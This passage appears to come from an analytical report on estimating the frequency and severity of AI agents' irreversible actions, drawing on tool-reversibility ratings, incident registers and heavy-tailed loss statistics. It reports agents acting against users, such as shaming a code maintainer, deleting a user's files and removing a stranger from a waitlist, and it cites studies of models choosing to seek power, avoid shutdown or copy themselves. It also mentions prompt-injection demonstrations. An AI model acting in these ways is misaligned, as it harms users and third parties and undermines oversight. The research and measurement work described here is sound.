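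Compensation is a weaker standard. The result only has to be close enough for the user to accept, though the user must be able to know the cost in advance. Waghmare and Sufi point out that having a refund or delete command doesn't prove that an action meets this standard, because the command may not affect all of the action's consequences.

Any intended disclosure to outsiders counts as R4, even if the sender can delete the message afterwards, since the recipient may already have read it. Automatic notifications are harder to classify. If an agent changes a calendar entry and the software emails the guests, the classification depends only on whether the entry can be changed back. A stricter reader could count every such email as a disclosure.

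The classes don't correspond exactly to recoverable and irreversible harm. The harm from most R3 actions is recoverable only if the outside person agrees to help and still has a copy. R4 includes unimportant disclosures. The classes also describe calls that work as requested, so they don't measure how often agents make those calls by mistake.

### How firm the ratings are

Waghmare and Sufi applied the classes to 536 tools from 20 servers that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting AI models to outside software. In their registry, 333 tools (62.1%) are in R0, 31 in R1, 18 in R2, 39 in R3 and 115 (21.5%) in R4. Each tool gets the class of its broadest effect, but rules lower the class for certain narrower uses. The authors produced the ratings with AI assistance and call them drafts.

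As a check, Sufi reviewed a sample of 150 tools drawn from all five classes. He rated 148 and left two unrated for lack of evidence. Of his ratings, 75 matched the registry, 67 were higher and six were lower. Agreement was lowest in the restorable class. Of the 31 sampled tools in that class, Sufi left one there, moved 15 to R2 and 15 to R3 or R4. He kept 30 of the 34 sampled R4 tools in R4.

Weighted by the number of tools in each class, Sufi's ratings put about 31% of the registry in R4, compared with the original 21.5%. The 31% is rough, because much of the increase comes from three tools that the registry had listed as having no effect, each of which stands for about ten others. The review also wasn't independent, since Sufi is a co-author and approved AI-proposed ratings in batches for 139 of the tools. The many disagreements mostly show that the ratings depend on the rater's assumptions,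 such as who can perform the recovery and whether an outsider might be watching.

MCP also lets a tool's maker label it as read-only or destructive. Waghmare and Sufi converted these labels into classes for 481 tools, and 118 of the results differed from their registry. Ten tools that the registry places in R4 had labels that converted to R0, so anyone relying on the labels would have treated those tools as harmless.

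### Trying to undo the actions

Waghmare and Sufi also carried out some of these actions and tried to reverse them. In the file tests, an agent edited a text file, and in some cases a person then edited the same file. The researchers compared three ways of recovering.

| What happened after the agent's edit | Restore the whole saved copy | Restore only if the file is unchanged | Merge the versions |
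|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Original restored | Original restored | Original restored |
| Someone edited another paragraph | Later edit lost | No restoration; later edit kept | Agent's edit removed, later edit kept |
| Someone edited the same line | Later edit lost | No restoration; later edit kept | No restoration; later edit kept |

The outcomes were the same for all four versions of the text. Restoring the saved copy always returned the file to its original state, but it also destroyed any work a colleague had added since the copy was saved. A test that only compares the file with the original would have recorded those cases as successes. PocketOS faced a similar problem with the bookings its customers had entered over the weekend.

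The next tests used Git, a program that stores successive versions of a project. Each saved version is a commit, and a "soft reset" takes the project's history back to an earlier commit without changing the files on disk. The reset successfully undid an ordinary commit. When the agent's commit completed a merge of two lines of work, the reset brought back the files but not Git's record that a merge was under way. When a colleague had added a commit after the agent's, going back one commit removed the colleague's commit from the history and left the agent's in place. The registry rates the commit tool R1, but Waghmare and Sufi conclude from these tests that the rating needs a condition.

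The results for databases were similar. In SQLite, a small database program, deleting a table that the agent had created usually returned the database to its earlier state, but an empty internal table remained if the deleted table had numbered its rows automatically. If somebody had added a row to the agent's table before it was deleted, that row was lost too, even though the database then looked exactly as it had before the agent acted.

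The tool for changing SQLite records saves each change immediately, so a later rollback command has nothing to reverse. The registry places this tool in R4. But here too, whether a change is permanent depends on what the firm has prepared, since the researchers could restore a changed record if they had saved the old values beforehand and nobody had changed it again.

Waghmare and Sufi chose these cases to test particular ratings and ran them on invented data, one change at a time. The tests show ways recovery can fail, but not how often it fails in practice.

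### Shares of tools and shares of calls

The registry's 21.5% is about 27 times Anthropic's 0.8%, but the figures are compatible because the registry counts each tool once, however often it is used, while Anthropic counts every use. For example, if an agent has four tools that read or edit files and one that sends email, one tool in five, or 20%, is irreversible. If the agent reads or edits files 124 times for every email it sends, 1 call in 125, or 0.8%, is irreversible.

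The gap also reflects other differences. The registry's ratings cover the broadest possible use of each tool, while Anthropic's figure covers what agents did with their tools. The tools came from different sources, and the raters followed different rules. The share of calls is the right figure for estimating a yearly frequency. The share of tools is more useful before deployment, when a firm is deciding what an agent should be able to do and has no record of calls.

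Zhai, Li and Wang (2026), in *Revisable by Design*, also count tools. Their question is how well an agent can adapt when its user changes a request halfway through, for instance from an indoor dinner to an outdoor barbecue. They sort actions into four classes: "idempotent" actions, by which they mean those that change nothing, and reversible, compensable and irreversible ones. (Programmers usually call an action idempotent if repeating it makes no further difference, which would include deleting a file.) A task's "reversibility ratio" is the share of its available tools that belong to the idempotent or reversible class:

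reversibility ratio = (idempotent tools + reversible tools) ÷ all tools available for the task

If R0 and R1 are treated as equivalent to those two classes, the ratio for the whole registry would be 364 out of 536, or 68%. The match isn't exact. Zhai and colleagues list a sent email as compensable because the agent can send a correction, whereas Waghmare and Sufi would put an email to an outsider in R4. Anthropic gives an email to a customer as its example of an irreversible action. Differences between the "irreversible shares" from these three sources would therefore partly reflect different definitions.

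Zhai and colleagues argue that no planning method can undo the effects of an irreversible action after the agent has taken it. This follows from their definitions and applies however capable the model is, since no model can unsend an email. They also claim that, on average, at least (1 − ratio) × n of any n actions will be compensable or irreversible. This holds only if the agent calls the tools for such actions at least in proportion to their number. For the five-tool agent, whose ratio is 0.8, the formula gives at least 25 such actions in 125 calls, but the agent takes one.

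The ratio also doesn't reflect the order of actions. In Zhai and colleagues' benchmark, agents search and draft for the first eight steps before sending anything. A user who changes the request during those steps loses very little, whatever the ratio.

The 1,008 test runs used the model DeepSeek-V3 and simulated tools. One method compensated for the earliest action that conflicted with the new request and continued from there. It discarded an average of 0.78 completed steps per run, compared with 11.41 when the agent undid what it could and started again, with results of about the same quality. The method's average quality score, on a scale of 1 to 5, was 3.70 when every tool was harmless or reversible and 2.92 when only a quarter were. Agents that knew the final request from the start also did worse when fewer tools were reversible, so some of the decline probably reflects harder tasks rather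 than the difficulty of undoing actions.

### Scoring how severe the errors are

None of these shares measures the size of the harm. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) includes severity in a set of twelve reliability measures. It explains why with two imaginary file agents that have the same accuracy score because both complete 80% of their tasks. One occasionally misnames a folder, while the other permanently deletes shared documents.

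To score severity, an AI model acting as judge looks for violations of set rules, such as a change that the customer didn't authorise or a refund of the wrong amount. A low-severity violation has a weight of 0.25, a medium one 0.5 and a high one 1. If a task contains several violations, only the worst counts. The safety score is then

safety = 1 − (share of tasks with a violation × average weight of those violations)

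On this scale, four low-severity violations equal one high-severity violation. Suppose agent A commits a low-severity violation in 4% of its tasks, and agent B commits a high-severity one in 1%. Both have a safety score of 0.99. If a low-severity violation costs $100 and a high-severity one costs $1 million, then over 1,000 tasks agent A's violations cost $4,000 and agent B's cost $10 million. The weights can't represent this difference, because no violation can have a weight above 1. The formula also has no separate term for whether the harm can be undone.

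Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall reliability score because an average could hide an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the other 1%. But their safety score is also an average. They trace its formula to Kaplan and Garrick, who define risk as a set of separate scenarios, each with its own likelihood and consequence. The paper's breakdown of violations by severity level preserves more of that information than the score does.

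The researchers tested 15 models. In simulated airline customer service, the newest committed markedly fewer violations than older ones, and high-severity violations were rare. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common kind. The ratings depend on the AI judge, which the researchers list as a limitation.

In the customer-service test, each model attempted 26 tasks five times under standard conditions, for a total of 130 attempts. Even if a model made no severe errors and the attempts were independent, its true rate of severe errors could still be as high as 2.3% (the upper end of a 95% confidence range). Showing that the rate is below 1 in 100,000 at the same confidence level would take about 300,000 attempts without a severe error.

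### Forecasting rare errors from small tests

A developer can learn more from each test by measuring how close the model came to failing, because an ordinary test would not distinguish a request that fails once in 10,000 attempts from one that never fails. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) estimates, for each request, the probability that the model's answer will show some unwanted behaviour. A developer can calculate this from the probabilities the model assigns to particular words, or estimate it by sending the same request many times.

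The forecast focuses on the riskiest requests and relies on the regular pattern that extreme values follow in many kinds of data. Jones and colleagues convert each request's failure probability, p, to a score, −log(−log p), which rises with p. Among the riskiest requests, the logarithm of the share of requests above a given score should fall in a straight line as the score rises. The researchers fit this line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it to larger numbers of requests.

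To see how the extension works, suppose that in a test of 1,000 requests, the riskiest 1 in 100 have failure probabilities of at least 0.0001, or 10^−4, and the riskiest 1 in 1,000 of at least 0.001, or 10^−3. The exponent has shrunk by a quarter, from 4 to 3. A straight line in the converted score means the exponent shrinks by another quarter with each tenfold increase in requests.

| Number of requests | Exponent | Expected failure probability of the riskiest request |
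|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4 | 0.01% |
| 1,000 | 3 | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | 2.25 | 0.6% |
| 100,000 | 1.69 | 2% |

The last two rows are forecasts. The riskiest request in a deployment of 100,000 requests would be about 20 times as likely to fail as the riskiest one in the test, even though the model is the same.

Small risks can also add up over many requests. If each of a million requests has a one-in-a-million chance of producing a failure, the chance of at least one failure is 63%. Jones and colleagues forecast both this combined risk and the risk from the single worst request.

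Their main tests used requests for instructions on making dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 requests to forecast the highest failure probability among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all test sizes, 72% of forecasts were that close, and 34% were too low. A simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores underestimated the probability 72% of the time. Some errors were very large, and the average error across all settings, measured on a logarithmic scale, was a factor of about 50.

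Another experiment is closer to what agents do. The researchers used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to generate 100,000 sets of instructions for AI assistants in fields such as sales and medicine, and measured how often each led the model to choose an answer in which it sought power, avoided being switched off or copied itself elsewhere. They also forecast how many sets of instructions would produce choices that hadn't appeared in the smaller test. These forecasts were off by a factor of about 11 on average, compared with more than 10,000 for the simpler method. But the questions were multiple-choice, and a model may behave differently when it has real tools.

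The same approach could help estimate the missing error rate for irreversible actions. A developer could collect situations in which agents pay invoices or delete records, rerun each one many times in a test copy of the system, and estimate how often the agent makes a mistake. If the resulting forecast were accurate to within a factor of ten, an estimate of 80 mistakes a day would mean between 8 and 800. That 100-fold range is wide, but far narrower than the 10,000-fold range of the assumed rates.

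Jones and colleagues extended their forecasts by at most a factor of 1,000. The hypothetical billion calls a day would include about 2.9 billion irreversible actions a year, so forecasting within that limit would take about 2.9 million test situations. The researchers also assumed that requests in deployment resemble those in the test. That assumption becomes less accurate as people give agents new kinds of work, and it fails when an attacker looks for requests that nobody has tested.

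## What public incident registers can and cannot show

Tests can help estimate how often agents make irreversible mistakes, but not how much people lose as a result. The invented firm drew its curve by sorting the entries in its log by loss. Several organisations keep public registers of AI incidents, but these can't yet be used in the same way for AI agents. Most entries have no figure for the loss, the registers differ in what they count as one entry, and they don't record how much people used the agents.

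### The Agent Incident Registry

*The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) describes a catalogue of 487 agent-related records made public between 2022 and early September 2026. The researchers searched 17 kinds of source, including security advisories, court records and news reports, and found 602 candidates, then removed 115 by merging duplicates. They disclose a conflict of interest, since their employer sells security products for agents.

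Many of the records describe events that hurt nobody. For example, in June 2025 researchers showed that a specially written email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak data. Kumar and colleagues record this as a demonstration, because no customer is known to have lost anything that way, and Replit's database deletion as actual harm.

A generative AI system itself took the action in 336 of the records. Actual harm occurred in 81 of these (24%), but the share varies greatly with how the event became public.

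| How the event became public | Records | With actual harm |
|---|---|---|
| Real attack or attempted attack | 56 | 44 |
| Failure without an attacker | 38 | 34 |
| Responsible disclosure of a vulnerability | 164 | 2 |
| Research demonstration | 78 | 1 |
| All | 336 | 81 |

The 24% therefore depends heavily on how much security researchers publish. If they had published twice as many disclosures and demonstrations with the same results, the share would have been about 15%, even though agents would have been no safer. One research website supplied 75 of the 336 records, none of which involved actual harm. Without that site the share is 31%, and without the ten largest sources it is 40%. Kumar and colleagues repeatedly resampled the records by source and got a range of 15% to 38%, which describes the uncertainty in this collection rather than the chance that an agent will do harm.

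Comparisons within the registry have the same weakness. The registry lists actual harm in 54% of its records about fully autonomous agents and 8% of those about assistants. But 56% of the records about autonomous agents describe real attacks or failures, compared with 8% of those about assistants, so the difference in harm may only reflect where the records came from.

The full catalogue has 92 failures without an attacker, 87 of which caused actual harm. Most of those outside the 336 appear to involve physical machines run by other kinds of AI. These cases are useful to people who design tests because some security tests cover only attacks. Each of InjecAgent's 1,054 tests for agents includes a planted instruction from an attacker, so the set can't reveal an agent that deletes the wrong files when no attacker is involved. There is usually no reason to publish a mistake that hurts nobody,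 so the catalogue can't establish that 95% of such failures are harmful.

Kumar and colleagues decline to give failure rates because they don't know how many agents were running or how often the agents worked properly. They also left financial losses and reversibility out of their analysis because too few sources gave usable information about either. The registry therefore can't supply the loss figures for a curve's horizontal axis or separate recoverable incidents from irreversible ones. It counts a campaign with many victims as one record, which fits this report's definition of an incident, but plotting that incident would also require the victims' combined loss.

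### 698 cases from posts on X

A much larger set of recent cases comes from the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London research organisation. In *Scheming in the wild*, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) looked for "scheming", which they define as the covert pursuit of goals that conflict with those of an AI system's users or developers. They also counted behaviour that met only one part of this definition, such as openly ignoring an instruction.

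The researchers collected about 3.4 million posts on X from October 2025 to March 2026 that mentioned AI and a problem and included an image or a link to a chat. An AI model filtered these down to 183,420. Claude Opus 4.6 then scored the remaining posts from 0 to 9, and 895 scored at least 5. Merging reports of the same event and removing experiments left 698 incidents. On a test set of 52 posts, Claude's scores agreed with the human consensus about as well as the two human reviewers agreed with each other.

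| Score | Incidents with at least this score |
|---|---|
| 5 | 698 |
| 6 | 182 |
| 7 | 30 |
| 8 | 1 |
| 9 | 0 |

The score mainly measures how strong the evidence of scheming is, with some allowance for how serious the behaviour was, so these numbers don't form a true frequency–severity curve, although they would look like a steep one on a graph. In the incident that scored 8, a maintainer of matplotlib, a widely used software library, rejected an agent's code, and the agent published a blog post shaming him. An incident in which another agent gave a stranger about $270,000 worth of cryptocurrency must have scored lower, although the financial loss was probably far greater.

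Most of the harms were small or easy to repair. In one exception, Google's coding tool Antigravity deleted everything on a user's drive, including years of photographs, perhaps permanently. Small harms can also be irreversible. Eastern Eye's *AI is lying, bypassing safeguards and ignoring instructions* (2026) describes a later case in which an agent removed a stranger from the waiting list for a gym class to give its user the place. The agent apologised but couldn't put the other person back.

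The centre has continued the count as the Loss of Control Observatory, which recorded more than 300 incidents in July 2026, almost twice June's number. The observatory counts an incident only if somebody notices the behaviour, recognises that it matters and posts about it on X. Most of this year's posts came from software developers, so the count could easily miss an agent that gave bad advice to hospital patients.

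### What counts as one entry

*AI Chatbots Increasingly Disobey Instructions and Cause Real-World Harm* (2026), an entry in the OECD's public monitor, covers the centre's whole study of nearly 700 cases. A second entry, *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (2026), covers the 300 or more cases from July. About 1,000 incidents in one register therefore correspond to two entries in the OECD's monitor, where the deletion at PocketOS has its own entry.

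The OECD's monitor groups news articles that cover the same event. Each entry is either an incident or a hazard, meaning something that could lead to harm but hasn't. The OECD says the monitor listed about 17,629 entries in September 2026. Kumar and colleagues explain that the MIT AI Incident Tracker takes incidents from the AI Incident Database and adds its own labels. Both the monitor and the tracker rate severity, but their ratings, like the grades in a risk matrix, can't replace dollar amounts.

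The AI Incident Database grows much more slowly than the observatory's count. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) reports 148 new incidents for May through July 2026. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists only 44 cases, all of which involve an agent knowingly acting against its user's intentions. METR, which evaluates AI models, scores each case on how far the agent exceeded its task and how much it hid, but not on the loss.

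| Register | One entry | Size | What it rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent Incident Registry | Event, campaign or vulnerability | 487 | Whether actual harm occurred |
| Centre for Long-Term Resilience | Incident in posts on X | 698 in five months | Mainly evidence of scheming |
| OECD monitor | Incident or hazard in the news | About 17,629 | Severity, among other things |
| MIT tracker | Incident from the AI Incident Database | Depends on that database | Severity, causes and type of risk |
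| METR | Agent's deliberate act against its user | 44 | Overreach and deception |

Combining these registers would count some events several times and mix leaks with warnings about possible leaks. The combined data would also have no common unit of severity.

### How reporting bends the curve

If larger losses were more likely to reach the register, the curve would be wrong even if every entry had a dollar figure. Suppose 1,000 firms each run a fleet like the invented one. Together they have a million incidents a year, and the true slope is −1. Suppose also that a $100 incident has a 0.1% chance of becoming public, and that this chance roughly triples with each tenfold increase in loss.

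| Loss per incident | True incidents | Chance of a report | Reported incidents | Reported incidents of at least this loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | 900,000 | 0.1% | 900 | 1,297 |
| $1,000 | 90,000 | 0.3% | 270 | 397 |
| $10,000 | 9,000 | 1% | 90 | 127 |
| $100,000 | 900 | 3% | 27 | 37 |
| $1,000,000 | 100 | 10% | 10 | 10 |

The reported curve has a slope of about −0.5 instead of −1. It is too low everywhere, by a factor of about 770 at the left end but only 10 at the right end. An analyst who trusted it would conclude that million-dollar incidents cause 72% of the losses, when the true share is 22%. The average reported incident costs about $10,800, compared with a true average of $460.

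More generally, if the chance of a report rises in proportion to x^β, where x is the loss, the tail exponent appears to be α − β instead of α. In this example β is about 0.5. An analyst can't estimate β from the register alone, and so can't tell a heavy tail from a moderate one with many small incidents missing.

Repeated reports of large incidents flatten the curve further. If the register entered each of the ten $1 million incidents three times, the slope would be about −0.4. Careful editors can prevent much of this duplication. Shaffer Shane and colleagues merged posts with similar descriptions and checked 14 viral incidents by hand. But editors may also merge separate incidents, such as when two users' agents delete similar files in the same week. Losing such cases lowers the left end of the curve.

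Some large losses also stay hidden. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) notes that many lawsuits end in private settlements and that an agent can seem to work normally while producing plausible but wrong results. If firms hid most of their largest losses, the reported curve would be too steep. For public registers, the missing small incidents probably matter more, because hardly anyone reports a $100 mistake. Still, correcting every curve in the same direction would be unsafe.

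Greater use of agents raises the whole frequency–severity curve. If a register doesn't record usage, readers can't tell whether the curve rose because people used agents more or because agents became more accident-prone. The slope can also change if people start using agents for riskier work, such as moving money.

The overlap between two registers can be used to estimate the total number of incidents, including those missing from both, but only if the registers are compiled independently. Suppose one register has 100 incidents, another has 50, and ten appear in both. The first register contains 20% of the second's incidents, so if it also contains 20% of all incidents, the total is 500. In practice, registers draw on many of the same news stories, so they share too many entries and the estimate comes out too low. Kumar and colleagues likewise warn that the duplicates among their sources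 can't show how many events nobody disclosed.

### Incidents per unit of use

Trout and colleagues tried to deal with the exposure problem by comparing the growth of incidents with the growth of use. They wanted a rate like road deaths per mile driven, but the available data allowed only an index that starts at 1 in 2023. Incidents roughly doubled each year, while usage grew to about 4.5 times its previous level. After two years the incident index stood at 3.77 and the usage index at 19.26, so incidents per unit of use had fallen to 0.196 of their 2023 level, a drop of about 80%.

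Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which sells AI insurance and produced the estimate. Several of his co-authors work for other insurers or brokers. The company has an interest in this result because a falling incident rate makes AI agents look insurable. But it published enough detail for readers to see what the indices contain.

The incident index averages four series:

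- generative-AI incidents in the AI Incident Database
- lawsuits about generative AI
- OpenAI's figures for complaints, moderation actions and reports to an American child-protection centre
- Anthropic's figures for banned accounts and reports to the same centre

Few of these measure mistakes by agents. A company that looks harder for misuse will ban more accounts even if its users behave no worse, and the lawsuits include disputes over copyright. The usage index is also broad, combining numbers of ChatGPT and Gemini users, daily messages, the amount of text that models process and business spending on AI models. Trout and colleagues acknowledge that the data are noisy, cover a short period and combine very different things.

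They tested the result by leaving out one or two series at a time, and the ratio fell in 44 of 45 combinations. With one series missing, its 2025 value was only 11% to 31% of the 2023 value. The ratio rose only when they removed both the AI Incident Database and the lawsuits, because the incident index then grew to about 146 times its starting value, far more than usage. They attribute this partly to gaps in the companies' 2023 figures, which is reasonable, but the exception also shows how much the result depends on news reports and lawsuits.

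Cases in the database and the courts are unlikely to increase as fast as usage. If agents caused as much harm per use in 2025 as in 2023, both sources would have needed about 19 times as many cases to show it. But a 19-fold increase in chatbot messages doesn't lead journalists to write 19 times as many stories about chatbots. If the share of incidents that became public fell by 80%, the ratio of cases to usage would fall by 80% without any improvement in safety. The OECD also reports that incidents have fallen as a share of AI news, but this is even weaker evidence about safety because product launches can increase the amount of AI news.

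The London centre's count suggests the opposite. It rose 4.9-fold in four months, from 65 incidents in the first month to 319 in the last. If usage was still growing by 350% a year, it would have reached about 1.65 times its starting level over the same period, so incidents per unit of use would have roughly tripled. That calculation isn't reliable either, because new tools for running agents appeared during those months and agent use may have grown much faster than AI use in general. Shaffer Shane and colleagues say the rise could reflect more use, different models or a greater willingness to report.

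The two measures of whether agents are becoming safer per task are therefore both weak, and they disagree. The 80% fall is evidence that reported problems grew more slowly than AI use up to 2025, but it isn't good evidence about agents that delete databases or send payments.

### Whether the largest losses are growing

Trout and colleagues also argue that the worst incidents are becoming more costly. Their examples begin in 2022 with Air Canada's chatbot, which invented a refund policy that the airline had to honour. Their example from 2025 is a solar company's lawsuit against Google over false statements in Google's AI search results. The company says these statements lost it contracts worth tens of millions of dollars. Trout and colleagues expect that some of the more recent lawsuits over deaths could each settle for millions or tens of millions.

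These examples show that people now bring much larger claims over AI. But the later amounts are allegations or forecasts. All the examples also concern what an AI system wrote, whereas an agent incident requires an action through a tool. Trout and colleagues add that Anthropic's Mythos models, with their safeguards off, could find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system. This demonstrated ability makes a very large loss more plausible, but it is not evidence that one has occurred.

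The largest loss also tends to grow as the number of incidents rises, even if each incident is as dangerous as before. When severity follows a curve with tail exponent α, the typical largest loss among n incidents grows in proportion to n^(1/α). Four times as many incidents would make the largest loss about four times as large at a slope of −1 (α = 1), and 16 times as large at a slope of −0.5 (α = 0.5). The jump from one refund to tens of millions of dollars is much bigger than this, but somebody chose those cases because they were striking. To show that the tail is getting heavier, an analyst would need the losses from all incidents above some size in each year.

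A better argument for rising severity doesn't depend on these cases. The same mistake does more damage when an agent has access to more valuable things, and firms are giving agents more access. Shaffer Shane and colleagues also make this point, and expect harms to grow as agents move from code and files into finance and infrastructure. The prediction is reasonable, though neither group has measured how quickly it is happening.

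Both of Trout's claims can be true at once. If incidents per unit of use fall by 80% while the average loss per incident rises fivefold, the expected loss per unit of use stays the same. With about 19 times as much use, total losses would be about 19 times as high. The firm's incident rate would have improved greatly, but its insurer would have no reason to charge less to cover each task.

### What a register needs to record

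Trout and colleagues propose a shared database for insurers that would record the type of system, the kind of harm, the estimated loss, the people or firms affected, the causes and the dates. They also want it to keep technical evidence such as logs of tool calls, which could show whether an agent misunderstood its instructions, followed an attacker's or had more access than its owner realised. A frequency–severity curve requires less information about causes, but the few fields it does need have to be filled in consistently.

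| Field | Why the curve needs it |
|---|---|
| Event number and merging rule | To count each incident once |
| Start date | To assign it to the right period of use |
| Actual harm, near miss or demonstration | To keep possible losses apart from real ones |
| Total loss, with a range and revision dates | To place the incident on the horizontal axis |
| Recovery time and residual loss | To separate recoverable from irreversible harm |
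| Model, tools and shared cause | To recognise one failure that affects many copies |
| Minimum loss for compulsory reporting | To know where the record should be complete |
| Total use by everyone the register covers | To turn counts into rates |

The last two fields describe the register as a whole, so more detailed incident reports can't supply them. Total use must include use by firms that had no incidents. Otherwise the incident rate will be too high, as it would be in a road safety study that counted only the miles driven by cars that crashed.

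Requiring firms to report every loss at or above a set amount would solve much of the problem with slopes. If the 1,000 invented firms had to report every loss of at least $100,000, and all complied, the register would contain 900 incidents of $100,000 and 100 of $1 million. That is 1,000 incidents of at least $100,000 and 100 of at least $1 million, which gives the correct slope of −1. The register would omit smaller losses, but an analyst could draw that part of the curve from a few firms' internal logs, because small incidents are common enough to appear there.

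Trout and colleagues want an anonymous, voluntary reporting system for AI like the one NASA runs for aviation, alongside compulsory disclosure of severe incidents. Voluntary reports can help identify hazards, but NASA states that its own can't be used to estimate how often events happen, as Kumar and colleagues point out. For example, a pilot's account of a near miss can reveal a confusing instrument without showing how many other pilots misread it.

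Insurers may be the first to have data on both losses and exposure, because they know which firms they cover and could ask for those firms' usage figures. Their claims tend to miss small losses and can understate large ones, but these gaps are easier to locate than those in the news. A policyholder that pays the first $50,000 of any loss has little reason to report a smaller one. If a policy pays at most $5 million and the insurer records only its own payment, a $40 million loss appears as $5 million. The register would need the full loss as well, since a few such cases could account for most of the total.

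## Data-breach losses and expected harm when the largest loss dominates

Records of data breaches go back to about 2000, and insurers have thousands of claims from other kinds of computer failure. Nearly all of this data predates AI agents, but it covers the high-severity end of the frequency–severity curve, where the agent registers have almost nothing. *Simplifying Cyber Cat(astrophe)s with Cyber Kittens* (Henderson, Solomko and colleagues, 2026) gives the newest estimate, a tail exponent of 0.74 for large cyber events, based on insurance claims from 2020 to 2024. If that exponent held for losses of every size, with no upper limit, the expected loss would be infinite.

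### The Pareto law and its mean

A straight line on logarithmic axes corresponds to the Pareto law, named after the economist Vilfredo Pareto, who used it to describe incomes:

P(X ≥ x) = (m/x)^α for x ≥ m

X is the loss from one incident, m is the smallest loss the power law covers, and α is the tail exponent. With m = $100 and α = 1, an incident has a 1 in 10,000 chance of costing at least $1 million, as in the invented fleet's log.

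The mean loss is the area under this curve on ordinary axes. Between zero and m the curve stands at 1, because every loss is at least m, so this part adds m. From m up to some larger loss H, the area is

m × (1 − (m/H)^(α−1)) ÷ (α − 1)

If α is above 1, the term (m/H)^(α−1) shrinks towards zero as H grows, which leaves m/(α − 1). Adding the first part gives

mean = m + m/(α − 1) = αm/(α − 1)

If α is below 1, the same term grows without limit, and so does the area. At α = 1 the area is m × ln(H/m), which also grows without limit, but slowly. The mean is therefore infinite at any α of 1 or less. Each loss is still finite, but the average never settles as the record lengthens, because occasionally a new loss is large enough to push it up again.

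The law also gives the worst incidents' share of total losses. One loss in 100 is at least 100^(1/α) times m. Losses above that level follow a Pareto law with the same α and a higher minimum, so their mean is 100^(1/α) times the overall mean. The worst 1% of incidents therefore account for 0.01 × 100^(1/α) = 0.01^(1−1/α) of the total.

| α | Mean loss | Loss that 1 incident in 100 reaches | Share of total from the worst 1% |
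|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.5m | 4.6m | 5% |
| 1.5 | 3m | 22m | 22% |
| 1.2 | 6m | 46m | 46% |

Because the power law has the same shape above any threshold, a loss that passes a high threshold will probably go well beyond it. At α = 1.5, losses of at least $1 million average $3 million, and losses of at least $10 million average $30 million.

### Why the largest loss drives the total

When two heavy-tailed losses add up to a very large total, usually only one of them is large, whereas two people who together weigh 250 kg are probably both heavy. Suppose two incidents follow the law above, with m = $100 and α = 1. The chance that at least one costs $1 million or more is about 1 in 5,000, while the chance that both cost $500,000 or more is 1 in 25 million. If the pair has cost over $1 million, one large loss therefore almost certainly accounts for most of the total.

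When α is above 1, the largest loss slowly becomes a smaller share of the total as the record gets longer, because the total grows in proportion to n, the number of losses, while the largest loss grows only in proportion to n^(1/α). When α is below 1, both grow in proportion to n^(1/α), so the largest loss keeps its share however long the record gets. *The Extreme Risk of Personal Data Breaches & The Erosion of Privacy* (Wheatley, Maillart and Sornette, 2015) gives a rule for this second case, in which the largest loss is about (1 − α)/α times as large as all the others combined. The largest loss is therefore about 43% of the combined size of the others at α = 0.7, and about equal to it at α = 0.5.

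The average of a small sample usually falls below the true mean, as with a single year of the invented fleet's log. When α = 1.2, the true mean is 6m, but a sample of 100 incidents has a 37% chance of including none from the worst 1% of the distribution, and such samples average only about 3.2m. A few samples contain a very large loss and far overshoot the mean, which balances the many that undershoot. For α between 1 and 2, the chance that a large sample's average is too low approaches 1/α, which is 67% at α = 1.5 and 83% at α = 1.2.

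When losses are heavy-tailed, more data improves the estimated average slowly. Halving its typical error takes four times as many incidents with light tails, eight times as many at α = 1.5, and 64 times as many at α = 1.2.

### Estimates from insurance claims

Henderson and colleagues studied events that hit several organisations at once, such as a faulty software update or an attack on a common supplier. They used Google's Gemini model to read the claim descriptions and separate one-off losses from those with a shared cause. They identified more than 150 shared events, linked to over 5,000 claims. When they checked 300 of the linked claims by hand, they found four mistakes.

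Insurers' payments stop at policy limits, so the researchers measured an event's size by the number of organisations that filed claims, giving more weight to years with fewer claims in the data. The four events that cost roughly $1 billion or more rank first, second, third and seventh by this weighted count, so it is a reasonable but imprecise guide to cost.

On the fitted line, events ten times as large are 5.5 times as rare. The largest event in the data, the theft of files through the transfer program MOVEit, caused a loss that the researchers value at $2 billion. They expect an event of that size about every 4 years and one 100 times as large, a $200 billion loss, about every 206 years. They argue that the insurance market could bear the larger loss because two natural disasters in the past 20 years each cost more.

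The 206-year return period is an average over 10,000 refits to resampled data, with a standard deviation of 621 years. Refits with steep lines give extremely long return periods, which raise the average. An exponent of 0.74 on its own gives about 127 years.

Expected annual losses can also be high for events with long return periods. Events of at least $2 billion every 4.2 years cost at least $0.5 billion a year on average. By the same forecast, events of at least $2 trillion happen about every 906 years and cost at least $2.2 billion a year on average. Most of the expected loss therefore comes from events far larger than any yet observed. This estimate assumes that the line stays straight that far out, which it may not. Henderson and colleagues point out that during the NotPetya malware outbreak, companies that heard about it switched off their computers before it reached them. Reactions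 like this would make the largest events rarer than forecast.

Losses in dollars also have heavy tails. Eling, Ibragimov and Ning (2023) analysed three databases in *Time dynamics of cyber risk* and found infinite means "in most cases". Only about 5% of the 111,253 incidents in one database had a known financial loss, so missing data could affect this result. The review *Infinite-mean models in risk management* (2024) gives tail exponents of 0.6 to 0.7 for cyber losses and 0.7 to 1.2 across eight lines of business for banks' operational losses, which include fraud, mistakes and system failures.

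### How one loss can change the exponent

Hill's estimator, one of the two methods that Eling and colleagues used, is a common way to estimate α. The analyst chooses a threshold, divides each loss above it by the threshold, and averages the natural logarithms of the results. The estimate of α is 1 divided by that average.

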